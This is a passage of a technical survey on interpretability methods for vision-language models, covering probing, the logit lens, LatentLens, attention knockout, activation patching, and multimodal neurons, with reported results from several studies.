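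A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because a probe that can memorise random labels might score well even if ELMo doesn't separate the words by part of speech. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

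Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. For a probe of object colours, a similar control could assign each kind of object a random colour, so that every dog counts as green and every car as yellow. A high score on this control would mean that the probe can recognise the object and recall its assigned colour.

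*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control. It argues that this makes the control unlike language and ideal for a probe that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, and finds this number more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings.

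Even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained text models to classify whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still predicted the tense of new sentences from one model's vectors with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of ordinary data.

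Much of this information came from the model's initial, pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for that kind of model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Vision-language models also start with pretrained parts, so LLaVA's visual tokens may contain a lamp's colour because the CLIP encoder recorded it, even if the language model never uses it.

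### An early study of image–text models

*Behind the Scene* (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020) probed LXMERT and UNITER, another early image–text model. Both models take an image as a set of detected regions. One probe took the hidden states of a region and of a noun phrase from the caption, and predicted whether the phrase described the region. For UNITER, it was right 56.9% of the time after the first layer and 58.4% after the last, compared with 50% for guessing.

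Another probe classified matching pairs into eight types, such as people, clothing or animals. It was right 93.5% of the time after UNITER's first layer, against 12.5% for a random guess. This result may have little to do with connecting words and images, although Cao and colleagues call it encouraging. The word "dog" is enough to identify the type as "animals", and the hidden state contains that word from the start. Only the matching task required comparing the phrase with the region, and the probe did little better than chance on that task. A probe given only the phrase would have shown how much of the 93.5% came from the words.

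The term "probing" is also used more loosely. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (2021) tests whether models can match images with sentences, without training a classifier on hidden states.

### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels or training. It applies the model's output matrix $E$ to the hidden state at any position $i$ after any layer $\ell$, not just at the end:

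$$P_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,h_i^{\ell}).$$

If $i$ is the visual token that covers the traffic light, a researcher can track the probabilities of "light" and "red" at that token from layer to layer.

It is not obvious that the lens should work at visual positions. Training scores only the text the model produces, so nothing directly forces the hidden state at a visual position to favour a word for what is there. The output matrix is also trained to predict the next token. When Krojer and colleagues applied the lens to an image of printed text, it returned "es" and "potato" at the word "couch", which are plausible continuations of the word but describe the patch poorly.

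### Where object information sits

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, first established which visual tokens matter for naming an object. They used simple COCO photographs with one small target object, and kept only those where LLaVA-1.5 recognised the object but failed once noise covered it. This excluded objects the model could guess from the scene. They then replaced selected visual tokens with an average token, computed from 50,000 other images, before passing them to the language model. The table gives the share of correct identifications that became wrong after the replacement.

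| Replaced tokens (average number) | Description | Yes/no question | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the object's patches (12.6) | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object's patches and their neighbours (33.4) | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Highest credit by integrated gradients (40) | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random (40) | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Unusually large vectors (3.1) | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |

Information about an object is therefore concentrated at and around its own position. The ring of neighbours matters a great deal, as expected when an encoder mixes information between patches. A few background tokens have unusually large vectors, which earlier work on image encoders had linked to information about the whole picture. Replacing these tokens had almost no effect (last row), which suggests that the model does not rely on them.

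The paper reports a dataset of 4,318 images, but the LLaVA-1.5 results for descriptions and yes/no questions seem to come from far fewer. Every percentage in those columns matches a fraction with a denominator of 39, or 41 for the random tokens, which suggests about 40 images. The results for a second model, LLaVA-Phi, are consistent with a sample of several hundred and show an even clearer effect. Replacing the object's patches and their neighbours spoiled 83% of descriptions and 86% of yes/no answers.

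Neo and colleagues then applied the logit lens to 170 photographs with larger objects. At the best layer for each photograph, the top word named the object at 23.7% of the object's patches. The best layer averaged 25.7 out of 33, so the names appear mostly late in the model. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, the share was 6.5%, again at a late layer.

Choosing the best layer separately for each photograph raises these figures, while requiring the exact name lowers them. For a patterned sweater, the lens returned "swe", "diam" and "cross", apparently for a diamond pattern, and none of these would count as the name of a labelled object. Still, at most patches of most objects, the top word was not the object's name.

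In a photograph of apples, the lens returned numbers at background patches, possibly counts of the apples. Replacing the tokens at those patches did not change the model's description, and the lens still returned the numbers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model's processing produces them. A word that the lens returns at a patch therefore may not come from that patch or affect the output.

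### Real and hallucinated objects

Do the same readings differ between objects that are in the picture and objects that a caption invents? Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, reduced the logit lens to one number per object. For an object name $o$, they took the highest probability at any of the $n$ visual tokens after any of the $L$ layers:

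$$c_o = \max_{1 \le \ell \le L,\; 1 \le i \le n} P_i^{\ell}(o).$$

They call this the internal confidence. In LLaVA-1.5 it is the largest of 18,432 probabilities, one for each of 576 image patches at each of 32 layers, so a single patch at a single layer determines the score. For one street photograph, the scores were 97.61% for "traffic light", 90.28% for "truck", 47.20% for "car" and 0.44% for "person".

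Jiang and colleagues compared how well internal confidence and output probability, the probability with which the model wrote the word, separated real from hallucinated objects in two models' captions of 5,000 COCO images. For LLaVA-1.5, the AUROC was 0.68 for internal confidence and 0.47 for output probability, which is no better than guessing. For InstructBLIP, the figures were 0.83 and 0.55. Using internal confidence also raised the AUROC for two newer models tested on 500 images, from 0.66 to 0.75 for LLaVA-NeXT and from 0.73 to 0.83 for Cambrian-1.

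An AUROC of 0.68 still means that a hallucinated object outscores a real one about a third of the time. Some of these errors probably come from the choice of word. Jiang and colleagues found that scores varied greatly between kinds of object, and they suggest that the model represents people with narrower words such as "skier" or "girl", which leaves little probability for "person". The 0.44% in the street photograph might therefore mean that nobody was there or that "person" was the wrong word to look up. Names with several tokens cause the opposite error, because the score uses whichever token has the highest probability. A high probability for "light" anywhere in the picture could raise the score for "traffic light".

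The readings also show where an object is. Jiang and colleagues took the highest probability at each patch and marked the patches above a threshold as the object. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, the overlap with the true outline (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 54.3%, compared with 39.3% for a map of LLaVA's attention weights. They then used these readings to edit hallucinated objects out of the hidden states.

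### LatentLens

The logit lens has only one vector for "light", whether the word refers to a lamp, a pale colour or a small weight. The embedding lens, an older method that compares a hidden state with the language model's input vectors for words, has the same limitation. Krojer and colleagues built LatentLens on the idea that a visual token, which already contains information about its surroundings, should be compared with word vectors that also contain information about the surrounding text.

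They ran 2.99 million short descriptions from the Visual Genome dataset, such as "stone tower with gold clocks", through the language model. At eight layers they stored the hidden states of the words, with at most 20 examples of each vocabulary token per layer. The stored state for "clocks" contains information about the stone tower, because attention has already read the earlier words. For a visual token with hidden state $h$, LatentLens searches for the stored state $r$ with the highest cosine similarity,

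$$\cos(h, r) = \frac{h \cdot r}{\|h\|\,\|r\|},$$

which depends on the directions of the two vectors and ignores their lengths. It returns the five closest words with their descriptions. A patch on the traffic light might come out as "light" in "a red traffic light above the road", while "light" in "a light brown coat" has a different stored state and would be further away. The neighbour can come from a different layer than the visual token. All three lenses choose from a ready-made list of words, whereas sparse autoencoders learn their own features.

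Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. They made nine by pairing three language models with three image encoders and training only the connector on captions. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5. For each model and layer, they sampled 100 patches. They gave GPT-5 the image, with a box around the patch and its neighbours, and the five words from one lens. A token counted as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that at least one word fitted. Averaged over models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

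These averages hide large differences between models and layers. On the three models built on the language model OLMo, the logit lens reached 60–80% at late layers, about as high as LatentLens. Its average is low mainly because it fails at early layers, which are far from the output matrix it uses. The embedding lens did well on OLMo and reached 70% on Molmo-72B, but stayed below 20% on the models built on Qwen2. The 24% is also not comparable to the 23.7% reported by Neo and colleagues, who accepted only the exact name of the object as the top word.

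LatentLens's interpretability scores averaged only 33–35% on two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues traced this to what they call hub neighbours, a few stored states that were the closest match for most visual tokens, whatever the image showed. They removed the problem by rescaling each vector component to a common mean and spread, separately for visual tokens and text. Interpretability then stayed at roughly 50–80% across all layers of the affected models.

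### Early visual tokens resemble text from middle layers

Krojer and colleagues found that the closest neighbours of visual tokens at the language model's input came mostly from middle layers, often layer 8 or 16, although one would expect them to be words at the input. With OLMo and the SigLIP encoder, for example, most of these neighbours were words as they appear after layer 8. Visual tokens matched text from their own layer only from about layer 8 on. All six existing models showed a similar pattern.

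A word has the same input vector in every sentence and gains context in later layers. In the models with a frozen language model, a text token's hidden state often had a cosine similarity below 0.4 with its own input vector by layer 4, while visual tokens often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. The image encoder has already largely combined each patch with its surroundings, so a visual token enters the language model in a form that text tokens reach only in later layers. This would also explain why the embedding lens misses so much, since it compares visual tokens with words that have no context.

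The layer numbers are approximate because the store covers only eight layers and excludes the input. In one model, Qwen2 with SigLIP, visual tokens from every layer were closest to text from layer 16. Krojer and colleagues looked for a few extreme vector components that might distort the similarities and found no systematic evidence of any. This is worth checking again because they later discovered hub neighbours, and a few hubs stored at layer 16 would produce the same pattern.

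### How far to trust the 68%

The judge is itself a vision-language model, with whatever priors such models have. Krojer and colleagues therefore labelled 1,020 cases by hand, drawn from all three lenses, and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Observed agreement of $p_o = 0.844$ and the reported kappa of 0.68 imply chance agreement of about 0.51. Kappa is zero for agreement at chance level and one for perfect agreement, so 0.68 is good, but the labels still disagreed in about one case in six. The people who designed the method also supplied the human labels. Errors of this size could shift the 68% by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a lead of 36 points over the next lens.

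A more serious worry is that the search always returns five neighbours, so a lenient judge may find one that fits. The criteria were broad enough to accept a word that named something visible at the patch, an idea connected with it, or something elsewhere in the image. Across ten of the models, these made up 65%, 19% and 16% of the fitting words, respectively.

Krojer and colleagues ran several controls that help set a baseline, all on OLMo with the CLIP encoder. The last row comes from a repeat of the training run.

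| Change to the model | Tokens judged interpretable | Neighbours shared with the original, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – |
| Different random seed | 72.7% | 2.5 |
| Linear connector | 72.1% | 2.1 |
| Captions of one sentence | 69.8% | 1.8 |
| Language model trained as well | 77.8% | 1.9 |
| Trained only to answer "top" or "bottom" | 38.1% | 0.0 |
| Connector after 100 of 12,000 training steps | 11.7% | – |

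With a barely trained connector, only about 12% of tokens passed, so the judge does not accept just any five words. The baseline is higher, at 38%, for the model that learned to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture. Its tokens passed because of a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", which fit many photographs. A stricter control would show the judge each patch with the neighbours of a patch from another photograph and count how often those pass.

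The exact words are less stable than the percentage. Changing only the random seed replaced half of the five neighbours, though mostly with related words. Using 1% of the store lowered the average over three models only from 72% to 67%. Krojer and colleagues also tried to improve the logit lens by training a small correction for each layer, a method called the tuned lens. It helped slightly on one of four models and worsened results on the other three.

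None of these controls tests whether the readable content affects the answer, and Krojer and colleagues state that they have not studied this. When they compared two image encoders with the language model LLaMA3, the model with more interpretable visual tokens wrote captions that scored lower. With DINOv2, which learned from images without text, 77.4% of visual tokens were interpretable, and a GPT-4o judge gave the captions 4.5 out of 10. With SigLIP, 62.3% were interpretable, and the captions scored 7.0.

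Krojer and colleagues tried setting 30% of the visual tokens to zero, either readable or unreadable ones, to see which loss hurt captions more. Some of the language models behaved strangely, and the team considered the results too preliminary to publish. They also propose pushing visual tokens towards different neighbours and checking whether the caption or answer changes accordingly. For the traffic light, that would mean moving the lamp's tokens from "red light" towards "green light" and asking for the colour again.

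## Following visual information through the model

Even if "red" can be decoded from the hidden states at a lamp's image patches, that information may not affect the model's answer. Researchers use attention knockout and activation patching to find out which information does.

### Attention knockout

A researcher closes a route by changing the causal mask. To test whether the question tokens take information from the picture, put the visual tokens in a source set $S$ and the question tokens in a target set $T$. At the chosen layers, the mask becomes

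$$M_{ik} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } k > i, \text{ or if } i \in T \text{ and } k \in S \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $i$ is the position that reads and $k$ the position it reads from. The blocked weights become zero, and the others grow to make up for them. If a question token gave 0.4 of its attention to the picture and 0.6 to the text, each of its text weights grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The knockout therefore removes the picture and also amplifies everything else the token reads.

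Zhang and colleagues measured the damage as a relative change. If the model gives its answer a probability of $p_1$ normally and $p_2$ with the route closed, the change is

$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%.$$

If the probability of an answer falls from 0.80 to 0.32, the relative change is −60%, even if the model still gives that answer because every alternative is less likely.

Blocking a route at a single layer is a weak test, since the same tokens can still get information from the image at the next layer. Zhang and colleagues blocked it at nine neighbouring layers at once and moved this window through the model. This makes the results less precise, because a drop at layer 10 comes from blocking the route at layers 6 to 14, and any of those layers could be responsible.

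### From the picture to the question to the answer

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to four models: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and two successors with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used six types of questions from GQA, with about 920 questions of each type. Three types offered a choice between two attributes, two categories or two relations ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?"). The other three asked what two objects have in common, asked whether certain objects are present, or asked for an attribute without offering options. The table shows the main results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers.

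| Blocked reading | Where the effect appears | Change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Question from picture | Layers 0–4 | About −60% on average |
| Question from picture | Around layer 10 | About −21% for four types, less for the other two |
| Final position from question | Middle layers | Up to about −30% for choices between attributes |
| Final position from picture | – | Very small, except slightly for open attribute questions |
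| Final position from itself | – | Negligible |

The picture therefore influences the answer mostly through the question tokens, in two separate ranges of layers. Zhang and colleagues divided the image patches into those that overlap an object named in the question and all the rest. Blocking the rest caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object's patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the model first copies general information about the whole scene into the question tokens, then adds details of the relevant objects, and finally passes the combined result to the last position.

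The order of these steps is well supported because it appears in all four models. The description of the early step as "general information" is less well supported. An object usually covers a minority of the patches, so blocking the rest closes many more connections and disturbs the model more. The image encoder has also already mixed information between patches, so the other patches contain some information about the object. Blocking equal numbers of both kinds would be a fairer comparison. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, less information moved from the other patches in the early step.

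Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the final position. Around the middle of the model, just after the objects' details have moved into the question tokens, the probability of the correct answer in lower case rose from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. It then fell as the probability of the same word with a capital letter rose. The model thus has the answer about halfway through and capitalizes it later.

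### Captions written without access to the picture

When a model writes a caption, it can get visual information for each new word directly from the image or indirectly from the tokens of the request, which have already attended to the image. In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) separated these two routes in InternVL2-76B. They gave the model 80 COCO photographs, each with the same request, "describe the image". After the first few layers, the generated words directed over 60% of their attention to the request, which made up less than 5% of the tokens.

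They then blocked the generated words from reading the visual tokens at every layer. The model still described the main objects and some of their positions. They scored this by having a language model list the objects in the normal caption and the new one, then match the two lists. Average F1 was 0.4, the score two captions would get if each named ten objects and four were the same. The score compares the model's own two captions, so an object invented in the normal caption counts as correct if it appears again in the new one.

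The request's tokens alone gave an F1 of 0.4, about half of the practical ceiling. That ceiling is the F1 of about 0.8 that Kaduri and colleagues found when they blocked the route only from layer 40 on, and they attribute the shortfall from 1.0 mainly to ambiguity in matching the objects. F1 rose most steeply as the starting layer of the block moved from 20 to 40, and a model that could access the image only in the middle quarter of its layers did almost as well as usual.

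In the opposite test, the generated tokens could attend to the image but the request's tokens could not, and F1 fell to zero. Kaduri and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs the summary held in the request's tokens. However, the model no longer produced meaningful descriptions, which could also happen if request tokens without image information differ so much from the later layers' usual input that they disrupt everything that follows. The earlier score of 0.4 is stronger evidence, because a disrupted model would be unlikely to name the right objects by accident.

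### Attention among visual tokens

Visual tokens also attend to each other inside the language model, although the image encoder has already mixed information between them. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (Kim, Ranjan et al., 2025) tested whether this matters by training LLaVA-style models in which visual tokens skip every attention layer. Text tokens could still attend to the visual tokens, and the feed-forward networks still processed them. The table gives the change in average score, in points, across 17 benchmarks in four groups.

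| Benchmarks | 3-billion-parameter language model | 7-billion-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detail | −14.4 | −4.2 |
| Text and charts | −16.7 | −4.2 |
| Knowledge | −2.9 | −1.9 |
| General | −15.7 | −1.5 |

These models were trained without the missing connections, so the losses cannot come from an unfamiliar intervention at run time. The losses show that the language model continues the image encoder's work, at least in the smaller model; the larger one learned to do most of its work without this attention. The change also stopped visual tokens from attending to the text before the image, so some of the loss may come from that rather than from patches being unable to attend to each other.

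With an ordinary causal mask, a patch at the top left of an image cannot attend to one at the bottom right, even though a picture has no natural reading order. The same team removed this restriction for visual tokens and also gave those tokens their own query, key and value matrices. Google's Gemma 3 also lets visual tokens from the same image attend to each other in both directions. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that these tokens still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image. The related T5Gemma 2 passes the image and prompt through an encoder in which every position can attend to every other. The states at a patch can therefore depend on the question, and a study of information flow would have to account for information moving from the question to the image.

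### Causal tracing and activation patching

A knockout shows that closing a route hurts. Activation patching tests whether a particular hidden state is enough to bring an answer back, or to bring in a different one. In causal tracing, the original form of the method, a researcher runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model sees the normal input, and the researcher saves its hidden states.
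2. In the corrupted run, the researcher damages the input so that the correct answer becomes unlikely.
3. In the restored run, the input is still damaged, but the researcher puts back one saved state and lets the model continue from there.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, brought the method to BLIP. This older model encodes the question while repeatedly reading from the image, and then passes the result to a separate answer decoder. They used questions about colour, which BLIP answered correctly 80% of the time, and corrupted the image by multiplying all 577 patch vectors by random noise. For a state at layer $L$ and token $T$, the score is

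$$\Gamma_{L,T} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

If the probability of "brown" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after putting back one state, that state scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

Over 200 examples, restoring a state had a large effect only at the last of the question encoder's twelve layers and at the last three layers of the decoder. Palit and colleagues suggest that BLIP may not use the image until the end, or that the final layers may override what earlier layers contributed. BLIP's design favours the second explanation, because when a state is restored at an early layer, the following layers read from the corrupted image again and can undo the restoration. No later layers reread the image after a state is restored at the last layer.

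The noise itself may also affect which components appear important. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a second real photograph that differs in one respect, such as a goat lying on grass instead of a puppy. They ask a question that offers both answers, then copy internal states from the puppy run into the goat run. In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5, this revealed effects from feed-forward networks in the middle layers, whereas noise had revealed them only in the last layers. Editing the picture with an image generator instead gave much the same pattern.

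Golovanevsky and colleagues support their method by citing earlier studies that also found middle layers important. That is a weak argument, since a new method should be able to contradict old results. A stronger one is that both pictures are ones the model could encounter in ordinary use. The two photographs may still differ in background or lighting, so the states moved between them can carry information about more than the animal. In LLaVA, the states with the largest effect were at the correct option's word in early layers and at the marker that opens the model's reply in later ones, which agrees with the order that Zhang and colleagues found.

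### Where the model looks up facts

Some questions need a fact that is not in the picture. Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, showed LLaVA a photograph of the Space Needle and asked which city "this building" is in. Adding noise to all 576 visual tokens did so much damage that restoring clean states rarely helped. The researchers instead corrupted the question, replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal", and measured how much restoring each layer raised the probability of "Seattle".

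In the vision-language model, the largest effects came from feed-forward networks in layers 1 to 4. When a text-only model with the same language backbone was given written versions of the questions, the largest effects came from layers 4 to 7. Basu and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model retrieves facts in earlier layers. They also found that attention in layers 16 and 17 contributed most to moving information from the words "this building" to the final position.

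Their corruption replaces words in the question but leaves the picture unchanged. The visual tokens come before the question, so their hidden states are identical in the clean and corrupted runs, and restoring them has no effect, however important they are. Effects can therefore appear only from the replaced words onward. Restoring early layers at those words may also partly undo the change of wording, which would look the same as retrieving a fact.

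Basu and colleagues studied the visual tokens using attention contributions, which combine attention weights with the vectors being attended to. In the first layer, roughly the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens, covering the bottom row and a half of the picture, contributed most to the words "this building". Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens hold a summary of the image, which is possible because they can attend to all the patches above them. But they are also the visual tokens closest to the question, which could explain their contribution instead, and this experiment did not test whether blocking or replacing them changed the answer.

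As a further test, they edited the weights of one early feed-forward layer to correct about 450 wrong answers. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, and to 0.76 when they reworded the question, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. Editing middle or late layers worked less well. Early layers are evidently a good place to change an answer, but this doesn't show that the original fact was stored there, because an edit can write a new association into a layer that never held the old one.

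### Two routes in newer models

The LLaVA and BLIP models in these studies are now old. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, with LLaVA-1.5 for comparison. They paired pictures that give different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. They then ran the model on one picture and replaced the hidden states of the question tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on the other picture. After this change, the visual tokens supported the first picture's answer and the question tokens supported the second's. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer supported by the question tokens.

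| Task | Drawings of shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Locate one object relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Locate an object in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

When the model names an object, information passes from the visual tokens to the answer without going through the question tokens. When it identifies a relation between two objects, the information goes through the question tokens, as Zhang and colleagues had found for all their question types. When it locates a single object, the information goes through the question tokens for photographs but not for drawings. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model must first find the object in a busy photograph. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL behaved the same way on every task, and InternVL3.5 also showed this pattern. LLaVA-1.5 used the question tokens to locate objects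 in drawings as well.

The form of the prompt matters too. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the question tokens began to carry the object's identity. Rewording the question without listing answers did not have this effect. Three of Zhang and colleagues' six question types list two options, which may be one reason they saw so little direct flow from the picture to the final position. They saw signs of it only in open questions about attributes.

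### Routes that replace each other

Salazar and colleagues also ran knockouts on Qwen3-VL-4B, and the results seem to contradict the patching results. Blocking the final position's access to the picture changed accuracy by only −1.5 to +3.6 points across all tasks, including naming objects, where patching had shown that the answer comes from the visual tokens.

To resolve this, they gave the model an image of pure noise and inserted the question states from a run with the real picture. The model named the right shape every time, and the right object in 81.9% of the photographs. The question tokens therefore contain the object's identity, and the model can use them if its usual route from the picture is blocked. A knockout that has no effect shows that the model can do without a route, but it may still use that route when it is available.

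The same problem affects single attention heads. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, cut them off from the picture one at a time while LLaVA-1.5-7B named the main object. In 80% of cases, no head accounted for more than 5% of the effect of cutting off all of them. They therefore disabled many random groups of heads and fitted a linear model,

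$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b,$$

where $x$ records which heads are intact and $\theta$ estimates how much each one adds to the answer's score. Across ten models, this explained at least 77% of the variation on average. A few heads were enough to restore most of the score, but it took many more removals to destroy it, so the model has spare heads for the job.

They also found that image information reaches the markers that open the model's reply. This complicates the result from Salazar and colleagues, who did not block or patch such markers. Part of what looks like a direct route from the picture to the final position may run through the markers, and some of the compensation after a knockout may too.

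One of Salazar and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 does not fit their account well. Their patching results indicate that LLaVA, too, takes a shape's identity directly from the visual tokens. But when they blocked the question tokens from attending to the visual tokens, leaving the direct route open, LLaVA's accuracy at naming shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, exactly its score without an image. Either LLaVA needs the question tokens more than patching suggests, or question tokens that lack information from the image disrupt the model, as may have happened in Kaduri and colleagues' captions. The same block did not reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on shapes.

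Information can also move through the tokens of earlier questions, a route that an experiment with a single question cannot reveal. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) examines 14 models, including Qwen3-VL, in conversations with several questions about one picture. The tokens of earlier questions pass on information from the picture, and the final position then attends more to the object that the current question is about.

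### Models that receive the image at several layers

In the original DeepStack model and its relatives, visual features enter at the language model's input and again at some deeper layers. Du and colleagues tested which entry point determines the model's answer by supplying features from different versions of the same photograph at different entry points. They recoloured one object, for example changing a red bus to blue. At that object's patches, they replaced the original features with those from the recoloured version, either only at the input or only at all later entry points, and asked the model what colour the object was. As a control, they also asked about a second, unchanged object. With two objects in each of 64 photographs, this gave 128 edits.

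The table shows how many answers about the recoloured object changed to "blue". The last three columns give accuracy on about 1,800 other attribute questions when both entries received the same picture or one received only zeros.

| Model | Changed at input | Changed at later entries | Accuracy, both entries | Later entries zeroed | Input zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack-L-Vicuna-7B | 6 of 128 (5%) | 80 of 128 (63%) | 79.5% | 77.9% | 76.1% |
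| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81 of 124 (65%) | 0 | 72.5% | 72.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93 of 126 (74%) | 0 | 72.8% | 71.9% | 67.6% |

The control answers hardly changed, so the edits affected the intended object. DeepStack's answers followed its later entries, while both Qwen models' answers followed the input. The same was true of all seven models that Du and colleagues tested in the Qwen family. They conclude that one cannot infer an entry's role from the architecture. The colour test alone does not quite prove this, because the designs differ. DeepStack's later entries carry a sharper version of the picture with four times as many tokens, while Qwen's carry intermediate encoder features on the same grid as the input.

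Better evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B, which share a design. Du and colleagues blurred pictures of striped shapes until each model had lost 50 points of accuracy at identifying the stripes' direction. They then left the input blurred but restored the sharp picture at the later points where image information enters the model. The 32B model regained 48 points and the 8B model only 8.

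Qwen's later entries can also affect its answers, although they changed none of its colour answers for the photographs. Conflicting stripes at the later entries changed 20% of the 32B model's answers when the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred, even though the model still answered every question about the blurred input correctly when the entries agreed. The effect of one route can therefore depend on the quality of the information arriving through another.

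DeepStack shows the reverse. Its later entries decide the answer when the two versions conflict, but its score drops by less than two points without them. Salazar and colleagues found the same kind of redundancy between visual tokens and question tokens. Measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal it.

The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. Granite Vision, another model of this kind, had an accuracy of 73.3% with both entries intact. This fell to 11.7% when Du and colleagues set the input features to zero, but only to 69.8% when they used the average features of other images. DeepStack showed the opposite pattern, with 76.1% for zeros and 29.4% for the average. Someone who tried only one replacement could therefore conclude that a model depends on its input entry when accuracy fell only because the replacement vector was unfamiliar.

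Most of the studies other than Du and colleagues' excluded pictures that a model got wrong. Zhang and colleagues chose question types on which the models did well and analysed only correct answers, and Salazar and colleagues required the model to be right about both pictures in a pair. There is good reason for this, because researchers cannot restore an answer that the model never had. But Qwen3-VL-4B was right on only 55.7% of open questions about where an object is in a photograph. For nearly half of those questions, the routes described here are unconfirmed, and the information may have taken another path, stopped on the way or never left the image encoder.

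## Neurons, features and circuits

Patching a hidden state can show that information about a lamp's colour passes through a certain layer, but not which part of the layer handles it, because patching replaces thousands of values at once. To find that part, researchers study single neurons, features extracted from many neurons, and circuits, which are small sets of connected components that together carry out one behaviour.

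### Neurons that turn images into words

A feed-forward network computes one number per neuron from the hidden state, multiplies each neuron's output vector by that number, and adds up the results. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons whose output vectors bring the content of an image into the caption. They used GPT-J, a text-only language model with 6 billion parameters, and kept its weights fixed. The image encoder had been trained on images alone, so only the linear connector between it and GPT-J had been trained on images paired with text.

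For the first noun of each caption, they scored every neuron by

$$g_k = z_k\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_k},$$

where $z_k$ is the neuron's value at an image patch and $y$ is the noun's score before softmax. A neuron with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.2. To see which words a neuron promotes, they multiplied its output vector by the model's output matrix, which amounts to a logit lens for weights. One neuron in layer 14 responded to horses in photographs and promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies". Most of the highest-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28. About half of these neurons promoted mostly English words, and the rest promoted fragments and punctuation.

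Schwettmann and colleagues then switched neurons off in order of their scores. Switching off 6,400 of them, about 1.4% of the total, cut the noun's probability by 80% on average. Switching off as many random neurons in the same layers hardly changed it. The captions also changed. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" with 100 neurons off and "a tiger" with 3,200 off.

Random neurons are a weak control here, because most neurons contribute almost nothing to any given word, while the chosen ones had the largest estimated effect on the word being measured. A stricter test would switch off the top neurons for "car" and check whether the model still produces "dog". The tiger example suggests the effect is somewhat specific, since the model no longer mentioned the pets but still described an animal.

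### Why a neuron may stand for several things

For one photograph, most of the top neurons promoted words about vehicles, but another promoted both "traffic" and "network". OpenAI had earlier found neurons in CLIP that were mostly easy to interpret but responded to several distinct cases. One common explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that a neural network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of all neurons.

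Three concepts can share two neurons, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

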